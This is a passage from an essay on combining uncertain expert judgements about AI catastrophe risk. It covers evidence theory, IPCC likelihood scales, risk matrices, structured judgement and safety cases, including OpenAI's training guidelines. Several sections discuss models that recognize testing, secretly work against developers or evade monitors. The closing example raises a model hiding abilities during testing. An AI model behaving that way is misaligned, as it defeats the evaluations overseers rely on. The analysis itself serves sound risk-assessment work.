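Suppose expert A is 15% confident that there will be a catastrophe and expert B is 20% confident. To combine their views, an assessor first has to know what they mean by the remaining 85% and 80%.

If they mean evidence against a catastrophe, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The assessor multiplies each of A's weights by each of B's:

- Both point to a catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.
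- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
- They contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and scales up the rest, so belief in a catastrophe is 3% ÷ 71%, or 4.2%. Ronald Yager's alternative treats the contradiction as ignorance, so belief is 3% and plausibility is 3% + 29% = 32%.

If the experts mean that they don't know, their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The experts don't contradict each other, so combining their triplets leaves a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 not assigned to a catastrophe.

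| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |

The same two statements lead the assessor to beliefs that differ by a factor of more than ten, depending on which rule she uses. She should therefore ask the experts what they meant before choosing a rule.

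The 4.2% may look strange because it is lower than either expert's figure. When the experts admit no ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem with an even chance as the starting point, so anyone who says less than 50% counts as evidence against a catastrophe. In odds, the combination is

A's odds × B's odds ÷ starting odds.

If two experts both started from even odds and moved to 15% and 20% because of separate evidence, their combined odds are 0.176 × 0.25 ÷ 1 = 0.044, a probability of 4.2%. If they both started from 1% instead, the combined odds are 0.044 × 99 = 4.4, a probability of 81%. An assessor who doesn't ask where the experts started could therefore get very different answers from the same two estimates.

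She can also discount experts she doesn't fully trust. If she considers A and B only 30% reliable, she multiplies C and N by 0.3 and moves the rest to ignorance, which gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The two rules now nearly agree, because the discounted opinions conflict much less. Dempster's rule gives a belief of 7.8% and a plausibility of 58%, and Yager's gives 7.6% and 59%.

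### Shared evidence and sharp conflict

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, and Daniel points out that users of Dempster's rule often can't verify this. Ten experts might read the same three papers and each be 20% confident in a claim. If the remaining 80% represents ignorance, their combined belief is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If it represents evidence against the claim, the rule gives about one in a million. Both calculations treat ten readings of the same three papers as independent evidence.

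Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling when experts interpret the same evidence differently. The assessor raises each expert's weights to a power, using powers that add up to one, then multiplies the results across experts and rescales them to sum to one. With equal powers, A and B give √(0.15 × 0.2) = 0.173 for a catastrophe and √(0.85 × 0.8) = 0.825 against, which rescales to 17.4%. If ten experts all give 20%, the pooled figure is also 20%. A drawback is that one expert who gives zero weight to the evidence against a catastrophe reduces that weight to zero for the whole group.

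AI experts usually fall between these cases, because they read much of the same literature but their own experience differs. An assessor can calculate the result both ways. If the difference would change the decision, the assessor can find out what each expert's view is based on.

Lotfi Zadeh, the mathematician who founded fuzzy logic, found a problem with Dempster's rule. Suppose one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%, while a second is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. They agree only on the tumour, with a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as contradiction, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. Applying the rule to forecasts about AI could likewise yield certainty of a takeover if one adviser is 99% sure that progress will stall, another is 99% sure that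 alignment will prove easy, and each gives a takeover 1%.

According to *Zadeh Example*, R. Haenni argued in 2005 that the fault lies more in how Zadeh modelled the case than in the rule. Each doctor gives the other's diagnosis no chance, and the calculation treats both doctors as completely reliable. If each is 90% reliable, the rule gives meningitis and concussion about 47% each, the tumour 1%, and ignorance 5%. This is a good defence of the rule, but it helps only an assessor who can judge how reliable her experts are. Yager's rule, applied to the original figures, would leave her with almost complete ignorance, but she could at least tell that something is wrong.

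### Pearl's objection

In *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed Bayesian networks, questions whether belief is the right quantity to calculate. In his interpretation, belief is the probability that the evidence proves a claim, which is different from the probability that the claim is true. An engineer repairing a circuit wants to know how likely a part is to be faulty, and the probability that she could prove it faulty may be much lower.

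He illustrates the difference with a story about a sandwich that is either ham or turkey. Peter will toss a coin to guess which, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's chance of winning is 50%, but his belief that he will win is zero, because neither heads nor tails guarantees a correct guess while the filling is unknown. Learning the filling, whether it is ham or turkey, would raise his belief to 50%, because one side of the coin would then guarantee a win. Someone who acted on belief might therefore pay for information that can't help him, which violates Savage's sure-thing principle. A government could make the same mistake by commissioning a study that would raise its belief in a catastrophe by the same amount whatever the researchers found.

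Another of Pearl's examples is more damaging to Lohn's proposal. A court has found one of three prisoners guilty, and each is equally likely to be that prisoner. The jailer then names prisoner 2 as innocent. If prisoner 1 is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how he would have chosen. The probability that prisoner 1 is guilty could therefore be anywhere from zero to one half. Dempster's rule gives exactly one half for both belief and plausibility, so the gap between them, which was supposed to measure ignorance, disappears even though nobody has learned how the jailer chooses.

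Pearl also found that belief functions handle "if" statements badly. Suppose an expert is 90% certain of an attack if AI companies race and 70% certain if they don't. By common sense, she should be at least 70% certain of an attack overall, but the usual way of encoding such rules multiplies the two figures and gives 63%. Pathways to an AI catastrophe consist largely of conditional claims, so evidence theory is a poor tool for calculating the risk of a whole pathway.

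Defenders of the theory disputed how much this matters. Shafer (1992) based his interpretation of the theory on the partially reliable witness. *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions* accepted Pearl's argument under his assumptions but questioned whether they were always necessary. Pearl granted that the theory offers "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". He noticed that a person who says she thinks something is true but is "only 20% sure" expects her listener to become more confident of it, which fits a triplet of [0.2, 0, 0.8] better than a probability of 20%.

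The theory is useful for AI in cases like the witness example. Suppose testers find no dangerous capability in a model. An assessor is 80% sure that they ran the test properly, and if they did, the result is correct. Her belief that the model has the capability is 0, and her belief that it lacks the capability is 0.8. The remaining 0.2 is uncommitted, because a botched test is not evidence either way. She can record this as [0, 0.8, 0.2] and then use ordinary probabilities to make her decision.

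Lohn concedes that the different combination rules can give strange and varied results, and that none is always best. He also concedes that experts asked for belief and plausibility are still trying to put numbers on something unknowable, and have had less practice at this than at giving probabilities. He sees some reason to hope for greater accuracy, because it can be easier to judge an expert's reliability than the truth of her claim. But his main aim is to help people think and communicate about risk, and the two extra questions may be more useful for that than the arithmetic.

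### Ranges and strength-of-knowledge ratings

A simpler way to show ignorance is to give a range of probabilities. Ranges work well when a risk is split into conditional steps. If the chance of an attempted attack is between 10% and 50%, and the chance that an attempt succeeds is between 20% and 60%, the chance of a successful attack is between 2% and 30%. Decision rules for choosing with such a range have their own problems.

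The assessor has to specify what the ends of the range mean. A range of "2% to 30%" could cover every value she considers possible, the middle 90% of her own uncertainty, or the span between the lowest and highest answers from five experts. Readers also can't tell from the range alone whether it is wide because the experts disagree, because there is little data, or because the answer depends on a policy that nobody has chosen yet.

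Terje Aven, a risk scientist and former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, would add a judgement of how strong the knowledge behind the figure is. Aven (2016) reviews how risk analysts deal with deep uncertainty and surprises. He and Roger Flage had earlier proposed rating the strength of knowledge by how realistic the assumptions are, how much reliable data there is, how far experts agree, and how well they understand the process. A common version has three levels, and according to *Assessing the Strength of Knowledge*, knowledge is weak if it has even one of the warning signs, such as oversimplified assumptions or a lack of reliable data.

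The same figure can deserve different ratings for different purposes. In the 2025 laboratory trial, 5.2% of novices with AI completed the three central tasks. This figure might rate as medium for estimating how novices would do with the models of the time, because it comes from a randomized trial but rests on only four successes. It is weak for estimating how skilled attackers would do with today's models. Carlsmith's 40% for his fifth step, that humanity loses power, is weak for any purpose, because there are no cases to learn from and his reviewers disagreed enormously.

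Because one warning sign is enough to rate an estimate as weak, almost every estimate about AI catastrophe will get that rating, and the ratings won't help anyone choose between them. An assessor can avoid this by reporting the four points separately. If an estimate is weak only because there are few data, another trial would help, but more data of the same kind may not help if experts don't understand the process. She should also vary each doubtful assumption to see how much the answer changes, because she can leave until later any that barely affect it.

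*A classification system for characterizing the integrity and quality of evidence* (Tekhdi and Aven, 2023) treats assumptions and models as part of the evidence, along with data. This matters for AI because an estimate may combine excellent test results with an untested assumption that users can't get more capability out of a model than testers did.

### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

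The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) needs its hundreds of experts to express uncertainty in the same way. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives them one scale for how probable something is and another for how sound the finding is.

| Likelihood term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
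| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both, but it isn't a probability. Experts can have high confidence that an event is unlikely, such as a large asteroid striking next year.

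Under the guidance, experts state a finding only as precisely as their knowledge allows. If they poorly understand what determines a quantity, they report only the evidence and the level of agreement, and name the factors that matter. As their knowledge improves, they can give the direction of a change, then its order of magnitude, then a range, then a probability, and finally a full probability distribution. They should give a probability for an event only if their confidence is high or very high. They shouldn't use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know, so it would also be a mistake to give a probability of 50% out of ignorance.

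Very few claims about AI catastrophe would qualify for a probability. For the gradual loss of human influence, an assessor might only describe the evidence and the level of agreement. For the effect of AI on damage from cyberattacks, an assessor might give only a direction or an order of magnitude. The guidance also advises authors to judge causes and effects separately. An expert could be unsure whether AI will take power from humanity but have high confidence that a permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe.

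Each expert should write down a judgement before the group discusses it, because groups tend to converge and become overconfident. Authors should also consider stating both the chance that an outcome will happen and the chance that it won't, since people react more strongly to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving.

Climate authors have struggled to use the scales. *Confident, likely, or both* describes criticism that they applied the scales inconsistently and that the distinctions between the scales are unclear. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* says that "high confidence" at the end of a general statement may mean little more than "we think that".

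For AI risk, the likelihood scale is also too coarse at the bottom. The minister's $10 billion measure broke even at 0.05%. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both 0.9%, which would easily justify the measure, and 0.0001%, which wouldn't. An assessor who uses the scale needs to add several lower bands.

### How readers understand the words

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, had meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what probability they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

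Experiments have confirmed that readers can misinterpret words for probabilities. In 2009, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por reported on more than 200 people who had read sentences from a climate report and estimated the probabilities its authors intended. Readers' estimates varied widely, partly according to their views on climate change, and tended to be too close to 50%. They took "very likely" to mean well below 90% and "very unlikely" to mean well above 10%. Putting the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", helped more than giving readers the official table of definitions, which helped little.

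In a study published in 2014, Budescu and other colleagues repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers' estimates were again too close to 50%, and putting numbers beside the words brought the estimates nearer to the intended meaning and made the terms easier to tell apart. The pattern was similar in every sample. An assessor should therefore write the numbers beside the words each time and not rely on a table at the front.

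The severity of the outcome also affects how people read these words. In a 2003 experiment with science students, Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag found that readers may underestimate the probability of very harmful outcomes when authors use words with fixed definitions. In everyday speech, people choose stronger words for more serious events, and listeners allow for this. A reader might therefore take "unlikely" to mean a much smaller probability for extinction than for rain. This error is in the opposite direction to the tendency towards 50%, but the two may not cancel out.

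Even the people who write climate reports interpret the terms differently. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine De Bruin and colleagues surveyed authors from several disciplines. The probability ranges the respondents had in mind only partly matched the guidance, and they gave wider ranges when a likelihood term came with medium confidence than with high confidence. They evidently merged the two scales, which the guidance tries to keep separate.

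Adding a number to a word like "unlikely" makes its meaning clearer, but it can also make a guess look like a measurement. A note on the evidence is therefore even more necessary for "unlikely (5%)" than for "unlikely" alone.

### Matching the tool to the kind of ignorance

No single method covers every case, and an assessor may need several in the same report.

| What is missing | Suitable tool |
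|---|---|
| Only the outcome of a well-studied chance process | A single probability |
| The exact value of a quantity | A range, with the meaning of its ends |
| Assurance that a test or witness is reliable | Belief and plausibility |
| Agreement about the same evidence | Each expert's estimate, then logarithmic pooling if one figure is needed |
| Good data or tested assumptions | A strength-of-knowledge rating beside the estimate |
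| A clear event or a basic understanding of the process | Evidence and agreement in words, with no probability |

Possibilities that nobody has thought of are the hardest to include. Fioretti (2023), in *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice*, argues that an extended version of evidence theory can express the fear of such events, whereas probability theory covers only the possibilities someone currently has in mind. Someone using probabilities could add "something else" to her list, but she would still have to assign it a probability. With either method, she has no evidence about how much weight to give unknown possibilities. It is usually better to explain how she searched for pathways, who checked the list, and what kinds of surprise it would miss.

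For the biological pathway, an assessor might write: "In mid-2025, AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Our knowledge of AI's effect is medium for novices at that time and weak for skilled attackers now. We have limited evidence on how many groups would attempt an attack, so we give no probability for that." A minister who reads this knows which figure she can use, how far to trust it, and what her officials should study next.

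## Combining the parts into an overall judgement

At the last step, a minister wants to know whether the risk as a whole is acceptable, but the assessor has results of very different kinds. She may have a yearly rate for cyberattacks and a range for biological weapons. For the gradual loss of human influence, she has only a rating, such as "moderate", and a note that the evidence is thin. There may also be dangers that nobody has described, for which she has no results.

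It is easy to think that if every part is low, the whole must be low. Suppose there are eight independent pathways, each with a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe in the next ten years. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7%.

If "low" means anything up to 10%, eight pathways each rated low could have a combined risk of 57%. The threshold for "low" therefore has to be stricter for each pathway than for the total. An assessor who considers the total low only if it is below 1% could set the limit for each of the eight pathways at an eighth of that, or 0.125%.

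If the pathways depend on each other, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be from 1% to 8%. It is 1% if all eight catastrophes share a cause and always happen together, but then people would face eight disasters at once.

### Formulas and the worst pathway

A formula, the most obvious way to combine the parts, counts anything without a number as zero. Suppose an assessment multiplies each pathway's probability by its harm and adds up the results, but has numbers only for cyberattacks and pandemics. The total will be the same whether or not there is reason to fear a loss of control.

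A formula also needs to account for how the parts depend on each other. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten quantities has 45. Most current models treat all the quantities as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

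Converting the ratings to scores and averaging them can hide a pathway rated high. If low is 1 and high is 3, one high pathway and seven low ones average 1.25, which rounds to low.

A better simple rule is that the worst pathway sets the overall rating. The parts don't need a common unit, and low ratings elsewhere can't cancel out a high one. OpenAI uses something close to this rule in its Preparedness Framework, where one High capability is enough to require strong safeguards. But under this rule a model with one moderate pathway gets the same rating as a model with eight. A company could also make seven of a model's eight pathways much safer without improving the overall rating. The rule works best as a minimum, with the overall rating at least as bad as the worst pathway's and sometimes worse.

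### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The assessor places each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour gives the rating, typically green for low, yellow for medium and red for high. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, strongly recommend matrices to AI companies for comparing risks and setting priorities. They also describe a version with vulnerability in place of likelihood, which suits risks whose likelihood nobody can estimate.

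Cox (2008) proved in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a matrix can give a higher rating to a smaller risk. For example, two neighbouring cells might both cover losses from $10 billion to $100 billion, with the yellow cell covering likelihoods from 1% to 10% and the red cell covering anything above 10%. An 11% chance of losing $20 billion would then be rated red and a 9% chance of losing $90 billion yellow, although the expected loss is $2.2 billion in the first case and $8.1 billion in the second.

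- A 9% chance of losing $90 billion is an expected loss of $8.1 billion, and the matrix rates it yellow.
- An 11% chance of losing $11 billion is an expected loss of $1.2 billion, and the matrix rates it red.

Wherever two ratings meet, a risk with the lower rating can be larger than one with the higher rating. This happens when the first risk lies just on the lower-rated side of the border, with the worst harm its cell allows, and the second lies just across the border, with the mildest harm its cell allows. Moving the border creates similar pairs in the new location. A designer can at least prevent a red risk from being smaller than a green one, but only by ensuring that no red cell shares an edge with a green cell.

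These errors also occur in practice. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. An American military standard would rate the first leak medium, because each spill is negligible, and the second high. But the first leak spills 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week, over five times as much as the second.

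The errors are worst when severe risks tend to be unlikely. A random ranking can then be better than the matrix, as the management blog Eight to Late (2009) explains. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, the grid has two rows and two columns divided at 0.5, and each risk's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. A risk with a likelihood of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 gets a medium rating, and the product of the two is 0.065. A risk with a likelihood of 0.35 and a severity of 0.4 gets a low rating, but its product is 0.14. Every medium risk in this example has a smaller product than every low one. AI risks may well follow a similar pattern, since extinction is presumably less likely than a costly cyberattack.

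Some organizations number the levels of likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply them. This is a mistake if each level stands for ten times as much as the one below. A risk at level 3 on both scales scores 9, and one at levels 5 and 1 scores 5, even though their expected harm is the same. Adding the levels correctly gives both risks the same score, 6.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, examined Cox's objection using the risks of infection from blood transfusions. They still think a matrix can help people discuss which risks are high and which are low. An assessor of AI risk can reasonably use one to separate the risks that need attention this month from those that can wait, but shouldn't use it to rank risks in neighbouring cells. A matrix also rates each risk separately and doesn't show how to combine the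 ratings.

### Formulas against expert judgement

No formula covers everything, so someone has to make an overall judgement. Psychologists have studied such judgements for decades and found that people tend to make them poorly.

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinical prediction, in which an expert considers the facts and forms an opinion, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the facts. The predictions were about things such as whether a student would succeed or a prisoner would reoffend. The formula did at least as well as the expert in all but one of the studies. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 such studies, mostly from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis,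 while experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%.

One reason formulas often beat expert judgement is that people are inconsistent. A doctor may weigh the same symptoms differently in the morning and the afternoon, while a formula always gives the same answer. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even crude formulas with equal weights often beat experts. This matters for AI risk because nobody has the data to calculate proper weights. But someone still has to choose the right factors and know whether each one raises or lowers the risk.

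Meehl also described when an expert should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a man goes to the cinema nearly every Friday. If he has just broken his leg, anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. The danger is that experts overrule the formula too often, for reasons that turn out not to matter.

### Structured professional judgement

People who assess the risk of violence have tried to combine the strengths of both approaches. In structured professional judgement, the assessor rates a fixed list of factors and then gives her own overall rating. The best-known tool, the HCR-20, has twenty factors. Ten concern the person's history (such as earlier violence), five concern recent problems (such as symptoms of mental illness), and five concern the future (such as a lack of support after release).

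The assessor rates each factor as absent, partly present or present, and considers how relevant it is to the person being assessed. She then describes how violence might happen and what could prevent it. She rates the risk as low, moderate or high only after these steps. She doesn't have to add up the factors, because a single one, such as a plan to kill a particular person, can justify a high rating.

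Actuarial tools are the main alternative. They add up weighted factors and give the reoffending rate for people with similar scores. In 2009, Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon compared the methods across 118 samples of sex offenders. With actuarial tools designed to predict sexual offences, reoffenders scored an average of 0.67 standard deviations higher than non-reoffenders. The difference was 0.46 for structured judgement and 0.42 for unstructured judgement. In three studies, evaluators could adjust the actuarial result, and their adjustments made the predictions less accurate each time.

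The evidence on violence in general is more favourable to structured judgement. Min Yang, Stephen Wong and Jeremy Coid compared nine tools in 2010, including the HCR-20 and a leading actuarial tool, and found that they predicted violence about equally well. But many of the studies behind such comparisons simply added up the HCR-20's factors, so they tested the list of factors more than the final judgement.

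This suggests fairly clearly that a fixed list of factors is worth having when assessing AI risk, but that an unstructured final judgement may add little and can make the assessment worse. An assessor who departs from the ratings should have to explain why.

### The mediating assessments protocol

In 2019, Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a similar method for business decisions, called the mediating assessments protocol. It grew out of Kahneman's work for the Israeli army in the 1950s, when interviewers were choosing roles for recruits based on a general impression. He had them score six traits one at a time, then close their eyes and give an overall score. The total of the six scores predicted the recruits' performance much better than the old interviews had. To his surprise, the intuitive overall score did just as well.

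In the protocol, a company deciding whether to buy a rival first lists the six or so questions that matter most, such as whether the rival's technology is sound. Different people then answer each question from the facts, as independently as possible, comparing the case with similar past ones where they can. The board discusses the answers one at a time, and its members rate each answer privately before and after discussing it. They form an overall view only at the end.

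The order of the judgements matters because of the halo effect. Someone who already likes a deal tends to find its technology impressive and its price fair. A release team that has already decided a new AI model is safe may likewise read an ambiguous test result as a good one. A group that rates the test result before anyone mentions the release date is less likely to do so.

Much of the evidence for the protocol comes from hiring, where structured interviews predict job performance better than free conversation. The whole protocol has had little direct testing on strategic decisions, and a company rarely learns what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

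### Judgement without feedback

These methods come from fields where researchers can learn the outcomes, for example by following released prisoners and recording who reoffended. Even so, when Seena Fazel and colleagues combined 73 samples in 2012, only 41% of the people rated moderate or high risk by tools for predicting violence went on to commit a violent offence. Nobody can do a similar study of AI catastrophes, so assessors have no past cases from which to choose the factors or set their weights.

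The weakness of formulas in this field is no reason to prefer a veteran researcher's gut feeling, because expert intuition is weak here too. Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about how far to trust intuition, concluded in 2009 that people develop reliable intuition only if their field has regular patterns and they get enough feedback to learn them. A firefighter may meet both conditions, but nobody judging the risk of an AI takeover does.

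The reduction in inconsistency does carry over. For numerical estimates,

average squared error = bias² + noise²,

where bias is how far the estimates are wrong on average and noise is how much they vary around their own average. If a group's estimates are 10 percentage points too low on average and also vary by 10 points, the error is 100 + 100 = 200. A method that removes the noise halves it, even if nobody knows about the bias. The group can also measure its noise without waiting for a catastrophe, by having two teams assess the same case separately. But it can't measure its bias in this way.

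Teams do get feedback on some parts of an assessment. If a team judges in March that no outsider will bypass a safeguard before June, it knows in June whether it was right. A record of such judgements would show who tends to be overconfident about safeguards, but it would be much weaker evidence of who is right about superintelligence.

An assessor can also test how much a verdict in words depends on each rating by raising the ratings one at a time, by one level each, and checking whether the verdict changes. If only the monitoring rating changes it, she should spend her remaining time on monitoring.

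### Safety cases

A safety case is a more demanding way to combine the parts. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. The person writing a safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can directly support each one. A reader who rejects the conclusion can then point to the claim she doubts.

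Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied a case for an AI system whose developer argues that it isn't capable enough to be dangerous. The main claim is that "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". It depends on two others:

- Even without safeguards, the system wouldn't help attackers carry out known kinds of attack.
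- The system poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

Testers can collect evidence about the attacks they anticipate, but they can't test for attacks that nobody has imagined. For those, the developer has to argue that it could respond in time. It claims that it would detect any new kind of attack within one day, revise the safety case within five more, and take the system offline within another day, for a total of at most seven days.

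To see how doubts combine, Barrett and colleagues gave these three claims illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, based on the evidence for each. They also gave probabilities to four assumptions, such as that the evidence is relevant to the claim. Multiplying all seven figures gives only about 20% confidence that the developer would respond in time. They also calculated a lower limit on this confidence by adding up the doubts and subtracting the total from 100%. The doubts add up to more than 100%, so the limit is zero.

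For 95% confidence in the seven-day response, each of the seven figures would have to be about 99.3%, since

0.993⁷ ≈ 95%.

At 95% each, the product would be just 70%. And the seven-day response is only a small part of the full case.

As with Carlsmith's steps, the product falls as the author divides the argument more finely, so nobody should use it to compare safety cases. The three claims may not be independent either, since the same overworked team might have to both detect attacks and shut the system down. A system can also be safe even if the argument for its safety is bad, so a 5% doubt about the argument isn't a 5% chance of a catastrophe.

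Two separate arguments for a claim can justify more confidence than one. If each has a 10% chance of being unsound and they fail independently, the chance that at least one is sound is 99%. Assuming independence needs care with AI systems, because seemingly separate arguments, such as one from clean test results and one from clean monitoring records, could both fail if a model recognizes when people are watching.

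Barrett and colleagues also describe a stricter way to handle doubt that requires no arithmetic. It comes from Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. A claim that faces a specific doubt counts as unsupported until the people making the case refute the doubt or accept it as a minor remaining risk. Every claim that depends on the unsupported one, up to the main claim, is also unsupported. A single unanswered question about whether the testers brought out a model's full abilities therefore leaves the whole case incomplete.

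This suits catastrophic risk better than a product of guesses, but it gives authors a reason not to look for doubts. Developers who write a safety case for their own system want the case to succeed. Barrett and colleagues compare them to defence lawyers and recommend appointing opponents to find flaws, first inside the company and then outside it. They cite an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. One of the people involved said the reviewers found it partly because they weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

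The hardest doubts to resolve are about dangers that nobody has described. If the authors aren't sure that monitoring would catch a new kind of attack, the method requires them to assess the remaining risk, which they can't do for an attack they can't imagine. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, arguing that society could withstand an attack and recover from it.

A safety case doesn't replace the estimates and ratings from the earlier steps. Jackson and colleagues note that safety cases aren't meant to cover every risk or estimate likelihoods. They think risk models should supply some of the evidence that a safety case organizes into an argument for a decision.

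### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, a few days after pausing training of its most capable models, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for using safety cases earlier in development. It proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

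The documentation covers training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognize that they are being tested, and set the levels of such recognition that would block a run. The guidelines apply only to training by reinforcement learning, not to using a model inside the company or releasing it.

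Much of the proposal is about who checks the argument. The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"), describes the process:

- Someone from another team writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
- A group of senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, reviews the case. Any of them can veto the run.
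- Oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
- If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a newly discovered security flaw, the company has a plan ready to pause every affected run.

Just as the worst pathway sets the rating, one reviewer's veto is enough to stop the run. If the run needed only a majority in favour, a flaw that only one reviewer noticed would not stop it. Suppose three reviewers each have a 70% chance of noticing a fatal flaw. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. But the reviewers read the same documents and work for the same company, so they may well miss the same things. Each of them also has to be willing to stop a very expensive run.

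Outside evaluators could help with this. In November 2026, according to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations to assess its models during training and internal use, and described their work as complementing its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers:

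1. Training didn't reward such behaviour.
2. Demanding tests don't bring it out.
3. Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, so multiplying the four probabilities would be a mistake. If monitors couldn't detect the reasoning, a clean record of internal use might only mean that nobody noticed any problems. Serious doubt about the fourth claim should therefore also lower confidence in the third.

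Apollo plans to publish its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. The blogger thezvi considers this weaker than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. In an earlier post, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi judged that the training guidelines would be a very large improvement if OpenAI carried them out in full, though perhaps still not enough.

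### A procedure with checks

An assessor can combine the useful parts of these methods in eight steps.

1. Before looking at the results, write down the possible verdicts and what each would mean for the decision. Add a default rule, for example that the overall rating is at least as bad as the worst part.
2. Have several people rate each part separately, before they discuss it. They should also rate how strong the evidence is.
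3. Add up the parts that have numbers, and list everything the total leaves out.
4. Ask someone who didn't work on the assessment to write the best case against the likely verdict.
5. Discuss one part at a time, then have everyone rate it again in private.
6. Have each person write down an overall verdict before hearing the others'.
7. Explain every departure from the default rule and from the sub-estimates.
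8. Publish the verdict with any dissent and the findings that would change it.

Suppose a ministry has to decide whether a company may release a new model. It will refuse if the model adds more than 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster that costs over $100 billion. The assessors estimate that the model adds 0.3 points through cyberattacks and between 0.1 and 0.5 points through biological weapons. They have no number for loss of control and know that their list of pathways is incomplete.

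The parts with numbers add up to at most 0.8 points, which leaves 0.2 for loss of control and all the unlisted dangers. The assessors therefore only have to say whether they are confident that these together add less than 0.2 points, without estimating how likely a loss of control is. Two of the five assessors are confident and three aren't.

The company then offers to check the identity of anyone who asks for advanced help with biology. The assessors expect this to halve the biological risk. The parts with numbers now come to at most 0.55 points, which leaves 0.45 for the parts without numbers. Four of the five assessors are confident that those parts come to less than that, and the group recommends release on condition that the checks are in place.

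This is still a judgement about a probability, and nobody can verify it. It is easier for the assessors to make than a full estimate, because someone who thinks the remainder is 0.01 points can agree with someone who thinks it is 0.3. If most of them had been unable to answer, they should have said so. The ministry would then have had to decide whether the company must show the model is safe or critics must show it is dangerous.

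The report includes the fifth assessor's dissent in her own words. She thinks the model may have hidden some of its abilities during testing. If she is right, the estimates for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control are all too low for the same reason, so the margin of 0.45 points offers little protection. The group can't rule this out, and says it would reverse its verdict if any test produced evidence that the model performed badly on purpose.

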